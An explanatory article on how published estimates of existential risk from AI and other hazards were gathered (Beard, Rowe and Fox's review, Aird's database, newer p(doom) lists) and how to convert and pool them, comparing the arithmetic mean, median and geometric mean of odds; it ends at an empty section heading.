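# Combining existential risk estimates from different studies and sources

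## The estimates and the two collections that gathered them

Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have published dozens of estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) wipes out humanity or does it some equally permanent harm. The estimates come from books, interviews, surveys and a few formal models, and those available in 2020 included 0.05%, 5%, 10% and 50%. They almost always differ in what was being estimated, over what period, and how the figure was reached. It helps to know these differences before averaging the estimates into a single number for dividing a research budget or writing a policy brief.

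An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Existential risk* is the probability of such a catastrophe, within a stated period if one is given. A *global catastrophe* is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover, so the term covers many more events. The difference matters more for some hazards than for others. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) polled people at an Oxford conference about disasters before 2100. The median answer was 5% for a natural pandemic that kills at least a billion people, but only 0.05% for one that kills everyone. For superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, both medians were 5%.

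*p(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and people often state it without a definition or a time period. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a probability from a person, from a single survey question to several rounds of discussion. *Pooling* means combining several probabilities into one by a fixed rule, such as averaging.

### Beard, Rowe and Fox's review of methods

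In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods…*, a paper in the journal *Futures* on how people put numbers on existential hazards, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) gathered 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They included claims about extinction, the collapse of civilisation and major catastrophes commonly associated with either, so the 67 claims do not all concern the same outcome. They focused on how people had produced the numbers. They sorted the methods into ten families and rated each from Very Low to High on four criteria: rigour (how well the method uses the little evidence there is), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could carry it out) and utility (whether the results are credible and help with policy). They made these ratings by informal judgement and do not claim that the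 four criteria matter equally.

For some hazards, such as asteroids, researchers can start from a record of past events, and astronomers track the asteroids that might strike next. There is no comparable record for AI. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their 66 sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Data would not have guaranteed agreement, though. Two papers on the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

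Six of the ten families matter for AI. An asterisk marks a rating in which the authors had less confidence.

| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | One person states a probability, with or without reasons | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion survey | Many people answer the same question and the surveyor reports a median or mean | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
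| Weighted aggregation | As in a survey, but some people's answers count for more | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Experts estimate, see one another's reasons and estimate again | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Fault tree | An analyst maps the combinations of events that lead to disaster and puts a probability on each event | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
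| Prediction market | Traders bet on the outcome, and the price gives the probability | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Individual opinions are easy to produce and report, especially when they come from someone famous. They also tend to be overconfident. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but Beard and colleagues found few estimators who said they had done any.

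A survey ought to improve on this, because the errors of many people partly cancel. The errors cancel only if people judge independently and do not share a bias, but surveyors have often handed out their forms at conferences, to people who know each other and have heard the same talks. Medians from a survey can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three people estimate the probability that superintelligence arrives and the probability that it kills everyone if it does. One answers 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each person's two answers gives 9%, 9% and 25%, and the median of those is 9%.

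Weighted aggregation aims to give better judges more weight. Roger Cooke's version tests experts on questions whose answers the organiser knows or can easily find. Another version uses superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-term forecasting questions. But nobody can score an expert on past extinctions, and the superforecasters' accuracy dropped markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead. When the review came out, nobody had applied either version to existential risk.

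To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards, joining events with "and" where all must happen and with "or" where any one would be enough, then combines the probabilities up the tree. The review's summary table, which the 2024 collection *An Anthology of Global Risk* reprints in full, lists AI as a use for only two methods, fault trees and opinion surveys. Since every AI source relied partly on opinion, the AI fault tree did too. The tree makes the reasoning visible and shows where someone might intervene, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

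Prediction markets cannot reward a correct bet on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a question on human extinction by 2100 and asked its users to answer in good faith. Beard and colleagues thought markets were more promising for predicting near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit.

Beard and colleagues most wanted to see more structured elicitation, which they call "enhanced solicitation" and which also includes training people before they estimate. In the Delphi technique, developed by the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, a facilitator collects estimates, sends round an anonymous summary with everyone's reasons, and asks for new estimates. Anyone far from the rest has to justify their position. The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) doesn't seek consensus. Participants argue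 openly, then submit final estimates anonymously. Patient questioning can also change what experts are willing to say. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they at first disputed that it could ever happen. He pressed them for a fundamental reason why it could not, and had them think about what properties the disease would need. They ended up in reasonable agreement, with one holdout. Structured elicitation is slow and needs enough willing experts, and discussion can also push a group towards its most extreme members. Beard and colleagues still considered AI a prime candidate for it, because the existing AI surveys were so unstructured. At the time, nobody had used Delphi to quantify any existential risk.

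Every method scored Low or worse on at least one criterion, so none was clearly the best. The authors were more critical of how researchers used the results. They found researchers repeating weak and even discredited estimates where better ones existed, in academic papers as well as in writing for the public. One figure for supervolcanic eruptions was still widely cited in the field, although it was higher than most others and many volcanologists thought it too pessimistic. The authors attributed much of the poor practice to concern about reputation, since estimators who admit uncertainty look less credible and those who explain their reasoning give critics something to attack.

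### Aird's database

Michael Aird, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, had a similar worry about one estimate in particular. He announced a public spreadsheet on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2020, in *Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020). He reckoned that most of his readers had at some point seen the 2008 Oxford survey's figure for extinction risk by 2100, and that it had probably influenced large decisions, including his own choice of career. The survey was an informal questionnaire, which is a weak basis for such decisions, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They also left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, in which case the published medians are too high.

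Aird feared that readers with so little to go on would anchor, keeping their own estimates close to the first figure they met. He also feared information cascades, in which people repeat a number because others have repeated it, until the repetition looks like evidence. He expected this to happen again with the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book the philosopher Toby Ord had just published. He thought a broad collection might help by drawing readers toward several different figures at once. He took many entries from the appendix to Beard, Rowe and Fox's review and added others from informal sources such as podcasts and interviews. *The importance and challenges of estimating existential risk*, his proposal for a talk on the project, put the total at about 70.

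Each row gives the estimator, the year, a description of what they were estimating, the figure, and its source. Other columns record whether Aird had properly read the source and whether Beard and colleagues had also listed it. The last column contains notes, which are often more informative than the figures.

Aird put conditional estimates on a separate sheet. A conditional estimate is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe if some assumption holds, while an unconditional estimate is their overall probability. Ord, for instance, thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and about a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future if they did. The 20% is conditional, and multiplying the two gives his unconditional 10%. The assumption can make a large difference. Rohin Shah, an AI safety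 researcher, gave about 5% overall for one kind of AI catastrophe, but about 70% if AI abilities jumped suddenly instead of growing step by step.

The table below gives seven of the nine AI entries on the unconditional sheet in Aird (2020), as of 20 May 2020. Ord's figure comes from his book, and James Fodor's comes from a critique of that book. Shah, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, who all worked on AI safety, gave theirs in conversation. The other two entries come from the Oxford survey and a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

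| Source | Year | Outcome | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" | By 2120 | About 10% |
| Conference survey | 2008 | Human extinction from superintelligent AI | By 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Researcher survey | 2017 | "Extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | None given | 5% |
| Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI that works against humans | None given | About 5% |
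| Christiano | 2019 | Loss of expected value of the future from failure to align AI, narrowly understood | None given | About 10% |
| Shlegeris | 2020 | Existential catastrophe that AI brings about | None given | 50% |
| Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, by one route | Next 100 years | 0.05% |

These figures date from 2020 and are a poor guide to what the same people think now. Shah had already moved to about 9% that year, according to Aird's note. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better alignment (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

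Shlegeris's figure is a thousand times Fodor's. Some of that gap is disagreement. Fodor was answering Ord directly, over the same hundred years, and still came out 200 times lower, although he considered only one route to catastrophe and left out the misuse of AI and conflict between powerful AI systems. Other differences in the table arise because the estimates answer different questions, not because people disagree. Christiano's 10% is the share of the future's expected value that he thought would be lost to alignment failure, not a probability of catastrophe. A 20% chance of losing half of that value would give the same figure as a 10% chance of losing all of it. Four of the seven entries have no time period. The 2017 question, about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, is most naturally read as assuming that such machines exist. Aird nevertheless listed it as unconditional,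 but put a very similar survey from 2016, with a mean of 18%, on the conditional sheet.

The two collections disagree about what the 2008 survey measured. Beard and colleagues' appendix gives no time frame for the survey's predictions. Aird suspected this was a mistake, and he was right, since Sandberg and Bostrom had asked about disasters "before 2100".

Several of the estimators had warned against taking their figures seriously. Ord wanted his to show only the right order of magnitude. Christiano said of his 10%, "it's kind of a random number", and that he would give different numbers if someone asked him again. Fodor said he believed there was too little information for a sensible estimate, and that he gave one mainly to show how far his view was from Ord's.

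Aird cautions on the front sheet that the entries are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or talked at length. He adds that most entries under a heading do not measure exactly the same thing, and that he may have misread some of them, since it is often hard to tell what someone was estimating. He last updated the sheet on 1 May 2023, and notes there that he now sees ways to improve it, along the lines of his later database of nuclear risk estimates. He invites others to copy the original and make the improvements.

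### Newer lists of p(doom) figures

*Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a set of slides that uses the nuclear database as its example, lists common faults in such collections: they go out of date, lump together different periods and outcomes, and give poor sources the same weight as good ones. Newer lists of p(doom) figures have fixed the first problem, at least for a while.

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, covers more than twenty named people and a few surveys, with a link to the source of each figure. It compares the figures with the risks of Russian roulette and of BASE jumping every week for a year. It defines p(doom) as the probability of "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and its examples include an AI-designed biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, which would be a global catastrophe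 but not necessarily an existential one. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. Estimates can also depend heavily on a condition. Joep Meindertsma, the group's founder, puts p(doom) at 40% and explains that the other 60% is largely the chance that "we can pause".

*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. Unlike Aird's columns, it groups people by their reasoning, from those who think outside control of AI is enough to those who think nobody can solve alignment. It also flags anyone who leads or co-founded a company building the most advanced systems, so readers can see who has a stake in the answer. The definitions, periods and conditions still vary from one person to the next, according to a note under the chart.

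News coverage has brought such figures to a much larger audience, usually in shorter form. On 9 September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic had drawn over 110 million views, Axios reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave his estimate as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Both articles also quoted an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was more specific than most, giving both an outcome and a period. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

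## Converting estimates to the same outcome, period and conditions

Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is for extinction within a decade, while Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe within a century, so averaging them sensibly requires converting at least one first. Converting the period requires a formula and an assumption about timing. Converting the outcome or the conditions usually requires estimating another probability.

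### Period

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p over T years, and the same probability r in every year that humanity reaches. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − r and through all T years with probability (1 − r)^T, which must equal 1 − p. Solving for r gives the annual rate:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

For a 10% risk over 100 years, the annual risk r is about 0.105%, which gives 8.1% over 80 years. Plain division is nearly as accurate for risks this small (0.1% a year, 8% over 80 years), but less accurate for larger ones. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. Even odds imply a risk of 0.71% a year by the formula, but only 0.52% by division.

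The formula assumes a constant rate, but in many accounts of AI risk, the danger is concentrated in the decades when people first build systems more capable than themselves. In these accounts, most of the risk is over if humanity is still in control after that transition. The table shows a 10% risk over a century spread in two ways.

| Years from now | Same rate throughout | All the risk in the first 30 years |
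|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 80 | 8.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 19% | 10% |

An estimate of 10% risk per century that doesn't specify timing is compatible with any figure from 0% to 10% for the first 80 years. The 80-year figure would be 0% if all the risk fell in the last 20 years of the century, and 10% if it all fell before then.

Converting an estimate from a short period to a long one is even less reliable. At a constant rate, 10% in a decade becomes 65% in a century, which Hubinger did not claim. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. The formula converts 30% to 6.9% per century, but if Leslie expected the danger to come early, the risk in the first century could be close to 30%.

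The annual rate also depends on the starting date. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction from any cause before 2100. Spread over the 92 years from the survey, that is 0.23% a year. Spreading the same 19% over the 80 years from 2020 raises the rate to 0.26%. But humanity had already survived the first twelve years, so at a constant 0.23% a year, the remaining risk in 2020 was about 17%.

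An estimate without a period can't be converted to an annual rate. If the estimator meant "ever", their estimate for any shorter period should still be no higher than that figure.

### Outcome

When one person estimates all three risks for the same period, the probability of extinction cannot exceed that of existential catastrophe, which cannot exceed that of global catastrophe. The collapse of civilisation is an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovers. This ordering shows whether substituting one outcome for another makes an estimate too high or too low, but not by how much.

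Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), supplied the missing step in a 2020 reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox's review. The review dealt only with probability, and Beard and colleagues acknowledged that the severity of many of the events in it was still to be determined. Baum split the probability of existential catastrophe from a given event into two factors:

P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2

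P1 is the probability that the event happens. P2 is the probability that, if it does, it is severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century (P1) at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential (P2) at about 2%. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%. Ordinary risk analysis can estimate P1, but estimating P2 requires research on how well the survivors would cope.

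P2 also depends on where the point of no return lies, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10% chance of killing at least 90% of humanity and a 2% chance of killing at least 99%. P2 is 10% if the point of no return is at 90%, and 2% if it is at 99%. Someone who finds the two equally plausible should use the average, 6%. Estimates for strict extinction can be far lower. Luke Oman, who had co-written a paper on the climate effects of nuclear war, put the chance that nobody would survive its worst soot scenario at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ord's 2% is at least 200 times higher. Some of the gap comes from disagreement and from somewhat different war scenarios, but Ord also counted futures in which people survive and never recover.

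Baum followed the review in setting his threshold at the collapse of civilisation, and he describes existential catastrophe as "roughly synonymous with global catastrophe". An estimate with this threshold is too high for existential catastrophe in the stricter sense because it includes collapses from which people recover. The size of the overestimate depends on how often they recover. GCRI's *Book Review* of *The Precipice* criticises Ord for believing strongly in civilisation's resilience, and a reader who agrees should raise his 2%.

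The two-factor formula is simplest for one sudden event. Baum pointed out that catastrophes unfold at different speeds and that several may happen at once, so the survivors of one have to cope with another. He also argued that methods that are easier to use tend to give poorer results, and that many decisions about risk do not need a probability.

In their answer, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off between ease and quality, but thought that researchers in the field could easily do better on both. They were more concerned about definitions, arguing that a term like "existential catastrophe" can be both non-normative, describing only what happens, and normative, also judging how bad it is. This makes conversion harder than Baum's formula suggests. Two people could agree on every fact about a future in which AI systems run the world and humans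 live in comfort but have no say in how it is run. If only one of them thinks that humanity has lost most of its potential, they will still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

Counting only extinction as an existential catastrophe would remove most of the judgement, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects that definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, partly because humanity is bound to go extinct eventually. She considers definitions based on lost potential or lost expected value instead. *Extinction of the human species*, a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), avoids the problem that extinction is inevitable by specifying "premature" extinction. But its definition refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might include AI systems that outlived their makers.

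An estimate of lost expected value, such as Christiano's 10% for alignment failure, gives only a minimum for the probability of failure. If no failure can destroy more than the whole value of the future, the probability is at least 10%, and it is higher if some failures destroy less. The probability could be below 10% if some failures lead to futures worse than having no future at all.

### Conditions

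To turn a conditional estimate into an overall one, a reader needs the probability of the condition, A, and the risk of catastrophe, C, both with and without it:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A)

If A is the event that people build advanced AI and C is a catastrophe caused by that AI, the second product is zero, which leaves a single multiplication, such as Ord's 50% × 20%.

The 2016 survey of AI experts on Aird's conditional sheet can be converted the same way. Its mean of 18% is conditional on human-level machine intelligence existing at some point. The result is 9% if the chance of building it by 2120 is 50%, and 16% if the chance is 90%. The 50% is Ord's 2020 estimate for something more intelligent than humanity, so anyone doing this conversion now needs a current figure. Neither result is exactly a probability of catastrophe by 2120, because the survey question was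 about the long run, and AI built before 2120 might cause a catastrophe long afterwards.

The full formula is useful for checking whether someone's estimates are consistent. Shah put the risk at 70% if AI abilities jump suddenly and at 5% overall. Taken literally, these estimates imply that he thought a jump was at most 7% likely, since any higher probability would push the overall risk above 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to about 9%, which raises that limit to 13%. This fits Aird's explanation that Shah had become more pessimistic about sudden jumps.

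Some estimates are conditional on the kind of AI. In a 2014 interview, the researcher Stuart Armstrong first gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI. He then lowered it to 50% for AI that is "actually superintelligent" and said 60% for AI in general. Aird's entry lists the risk as "50, 40, or 33%", so anyone who pools the estimate has to choose one of the three figures.

An estimate may also assume that nothing else destroys humanity first. Multiplying it by 1 − q, where q is the probability that another catastrophe comes first, gives the overall probability. This makes little difference at the levels of risk Ord estimated. His figures for risks other than AI total roughly 9%, including about 3% each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks of human making. Even if all of that risk came before AI, a conditional estimate of 10% for AI would fall only to 9.1%. If q were 50%,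 it would fall to 5%.

The condition that estimators most often leave unstated is how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe. Beard and colleagues generally assumed "business as usual", in which people keep reducing a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. They suspected that this overstates the danger because it leaves out future technology and better governance, although economic development could also make the world more fragile. Ord instead allowed for the efforts he expected people to make. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought people would remove one before the trigger was pulled. Taken literally, that is a risk of one in three under business as usual and one in six in his forecast. Shah's figures have the same ratio, about 10% without further work by people who prioritize the long-run future and 5% overall.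 Averaging Ord's estimate with business-as-usual figures therefore probably gives a result that is too high as a forecast and too low as a measure of the risk if nobody did more.

### Dickens's discount rate

In 2020 Michael Dickens used Aird's database to work out how fast philanthropists should spend their money. He started from Frank Ramsey's 1928 savings model. In its simplest version, the best share of a fund to spend each year equals the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less. Dickens saw no reason to value future people less, but he wanted to account for the chance that they would never exist. If extinction were the only reason to discount, a rate of 0.2% would mean spending $2 million a year from a $1 billion fund.

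He took extinction rates from three sources. A 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong put the risk from all causes except AI at 0.13% in a century, or 0.0013% a year. He derived a rate of 0.26% a year from the 2008 survey, apparently by counting from 2020. The other estimates in Aird's database had a median of 0.13% a year and a mean of 0.20%. The two 0.13% figures represent risks that differ by a factor of about a hundred, because the first is per century and the second is per year.

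A copy of Aird's sheet from May 2020, with added columns for annual and century rates, has eight usable estimates of total risk. They come from Ord, Leslie, Rees, the 2008 survey, the philosopher Will MacAskill, Metaculus users, a 2009 book chapter by Wells and a 2016 paper by Simpson.

| Source | Outcome | Original figure | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees | End of present civilisation | At least 50% by 2100 | 0.71% | 51.06% |
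| Wells | Extinction | 0.3–0.4% a year | 0.35% | 29.57% |
| 2008 survey | Extinction | 19% before 2100 | 0.23% | 20.47% |
| Simpson | Global catastrophe | 0.2% a year | 0.20% | 18.14% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | About 17% by 2120 | 0.19% | 17.00% |
| Leslie | Extinction | At least 30% in 500 years | 0.07% | 6.89% |
| MacAskill | Existential catastrophe | 1% this century | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Metaculus | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% | 1.25% |

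The annual rates in this copy have a mean of 0.22% and a median of 0.19%, while Dickens gives 0.20% and 0.13%. He may have used a different copy, but the difference is probably due to two estimates. Dickens had already counted the 2008 survey separately, and the rates here leave out an estimate of at least 3% "in the next century" from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, because the cell for its number of years has only a question mark. Removing the survey and adding 3% over 100 years gives his mean and median.

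Rees's estimate, which concerns civilisation, accounts for a large part of the mean. Without it, the mean of the other seven estimates is about 0.15%, while the median stays at 0.19%.

The order of averaging and converting also affects the result. Averaging the eight century figures gives 18.2%, but averaging the annual rates first and then converting the result to a century gives 19.9%. The second figure is higher because doubling an annual rate less than doubles the risk over a century, since extinction can happen only once. High annual rates therefore raise an average of rates more than they raise an average of century figures.

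The Metaculus entry also required choosing between its users' median estimate, which was 1% in July 2019, and their mean, which was 8%. Using the mean instead of the median would multiply that row's annual rate by about eight but raise the overall mean only from 0.22% to 0.23%. Dickens noted that he had treated two lower bounds as exact figures, which makes his averages too low. Rees's "no better than fifty-fifty" is arguably a third such bound.

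Dickens handled AI separately because an extremely good outcome could also make money useless, though he accepted that this might overlap with the extinction figures. He also made an error when converting the results of a 2013 survey, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020 and 50% by 2050. The annual-rate formula converts these to about 1.5% and 1.9% a year, but he reported 1.37% and 1.11%, which are close to the results of the compound growth formula, (1 + p)^(1/T) − 1.

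He calculated that at a constant extinction risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years. He found it implausible that the risk could stay that high for so long, so either the present risk is much lower or it will fall. A constant annual rate derived from century-long estimates is therefore unreliable for much longer periods.

Aird objected that Dickens had called the result an extinction rate, although some of the database entries measured something else. Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, Rees's for the end of present civilisation and Simpson's for global catastrophe. All three outcomes are broader than extinction, so including them makes an extinction rate too high. Aird added that existential risk might be the right quantity for a discount rate, since a permanent collapse or dystopia could also wipe out most of the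 value of later spending. In that case Ord's figure belongs in the average, and the pure extinction estimates make the average too low. Rees's and Simpson's estimates still make it too high, because civilisation might recover from the outcomes they cover.

These biases are hard to see in the averages. In the table, the four extinction estimates average 0.17% a year and the two existential catastrophe estimates average 0.10%, even though existential catastrophe includes extinction and so cannot be less likely. Different people made the two sets of estimates, and their disagreement has a larger effect than the difference in definitions.

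## How the choice of average changes the pooled figure

Even when the estimates refer to roughly the same thing, someone has to choose a rule for averaging them. People mostly use one of three. For n estimates, p1 to pn:

- The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number, (p1 + … + pn)/n.
- The *median* is the middle estimate in order of size, or the arithmetic mean of the middle two if n is even.
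- The *geometric mean of odds* starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25. It multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root, O = (o1 × … × on)^(1/n). The pooled probability is O/(1 + O). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the seven AI entries from Aird's database: 10%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 0.05%. These entries measure different things, so the results only illustrate how the rules behave and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

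| Entries | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 12.2% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Without Fodor's 0.05% | 14.2% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| Without Shlegeris's 50% | 5.8% | 5% | 3.0% |

Shlegeris's estimate accounts for more than half of the arithmetic mean, while Fodor's barely affects it. Fodor's estimate has much more effect on the geometric mean of odds, which doubles without it. If Fodor had said 0.0005% instead of 0.05%, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 12.1%, but the geometric mean of odds would have fallen to 2.6%. A single estimate of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other six estimates were.

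The rule uses odds because the geometric means of the plain probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe can add up to less than 100%. For the seven entries, they are 4.4% and 86.0%, which add up to only 90.4%. Pooling the odds instead always gives two probabilities that add up to 100%.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

In 2021 the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it had done well on questions with known answers. Ville Satopää and colleagues had tested several rules in 2014, using forecasts by 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. They compared the rules by Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. Simon M, a forum user, then tried the rules on about 850 resolved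 questions from Metaculus. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference than the choice of rule.

Some of this advantage may have come from underconfident forecasters. When every estimate is below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is never higher than the arithmetic mean and is usually closer to zero, which helps if the forecasters were underconfident. Sevilla tested this on Metaculus data by moving each rule's results further from 50%, by the amount that suited that rule best. The Brier scores were then identical, and the geometric mean of odds did better only on a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. None of this evidence comes from questions like human extinction, where the estimates are often far more extreme and nobody can check the answers.

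Sevilla's theoretical argument is that the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose one person puts a risk at 10% and another at 1%, and they agree that some finding is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each of them triples their odds, which gives 25% and 2.9%. The geometric mean of odds of the new estimates is 9.1%, and pooling the old estimates before tripling the odds also gives 9.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 14.0% if they update first and 14.9% if they pool first.

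A critic replied that the experts shouldn't keep equal weights after the finding, because it is also evidence about them. If the finding had a 60% chance of appearing when the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance when it isn't, then the expert at 10% gave the finding a 24% chance, and the expert at 1% gave it a 20.4% chance. Weighting their updated estimates 24 to 20.4 gives an arithmetic mean of 14.9%, the same as averaging first and then updating. So the arithmetic mean can be consistent too, if the weights change with the evidence.

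Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, examine a related argument in which two people start with the same opinions about a coin, watch different tosses, and each report a probability for every possible sequence of tosses. Pooling these reports geometrically gives exactly the probabilities one person would hold after watching all the tosses. But a report that detailed usually reveals what the person saw, so it would be easier to ask them directly.

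When people each report a single probability, as those who publish a p(doom) do, the arithmetic mean can do better than the geometric mean of odds. Suppose two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One sees 10 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees no heads in another 100 tosses of the same coin. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 10.8% and 1.0%. Someone who started with the same view and saw all 200 tosses would say 5.4%. The arithmetic mean is 5.9%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.3%. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that the arithmetic mean comes close in cases like this because the two samples are large, separate and equal in size.

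Sevilla also thought the arithmetic mean wastes the information in very low forecasts. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

This is a good argument if the low forecast comes from better information, but a low number alone does not show that. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay against Sevilla's rule, gives the example of two experts predicting the next 20 tosses of a coin. One considers every sequence equally likely, at just under one in a million each. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. In this example, the expert with the much higher number claims to have special knowledge.

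### When the arithmetic mean is right

If exactly one source is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. Toby Ord made this point in reply to Sevilla with an example of two surveyors who inspect a holiday rental. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other at 0.00000000001%. The chance of collapse is half of 50% plus half of almost nothing, or about 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 3 million, which would make it seem safe to stay the night.

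Another commenter objected that good forecasters almost never disagree by this much, unless one of them has already seen the answer or something has gone badly wrong. Ord answered that scientists do report such figures, as when they calculate a probability of one in a trillion and report it without allowing for a mistake in the calculation.

Even when one source is right, the arithmetic mean is not always the right input for further calculations. In another of Ord's examples, one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year and another gives it 0.1%. Its expected lifetime is 10 years if the first is right and 1,000 years if the second is, which averages to 505 years. Averaging the annual rates first gives 5.05%, and a lifetime of about 20 years. Anyone who wants a long-run result from several annual rates, as Dickens did, should calculate the result for each rate and then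 average those results.

The geometric mean of odds also has a problem when an event can happen in several ways. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert assigns 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. The arithmetic mean gives each a third. A commenter suggested scaling the results up to total 100%, but then the pooled probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others. The same thing could happen when someone splits a risk into accidents, misuse and war.

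Sometimes every average is wrong. In another example from the essay, two experts start at 50%, gather independent evidence, and both end up at 25%. Each expert's evidence is three to one against, which makes nine to one against together, so the combined answer is 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. All three rules give 25% in both cases.

After these discussions, Sevilla kept the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling experts' overall views, in which each expert has already weighed the competing arguments. For models with incompatible assumptions, Sevilla recommended the arithmetic mean. For example, a forecaster might estimate when advanced AI will arrive, first assuming that it grows out of today's methods and then assuming that it comes from simulating a brain. At most one of these assumptions is true, so the average should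 weight each forecast by the probability of its assumption. Sevilla suggested leaving out badly calibrated outliers or using the median.

The seven AI estimates don't all fit into one category. Most are overall views, or survey medians of them, which favours the geometric mean of odds. But Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe, so his 0.05% is closer to the output of a model, and including it cuts the result from 9.9% to 4.9%. The overall views may also rest on incompatible pictures of how AI will develop, with each person nearly certain of their own. In that case they are closer to Ord's surveyors, and the arithmetic mean is the better choice. Pooling all seven with one rule therefore requires judging how the estimators reached their numbers, and the database often doesn't include enough information to determine this.

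### Pooling an argument with several steps

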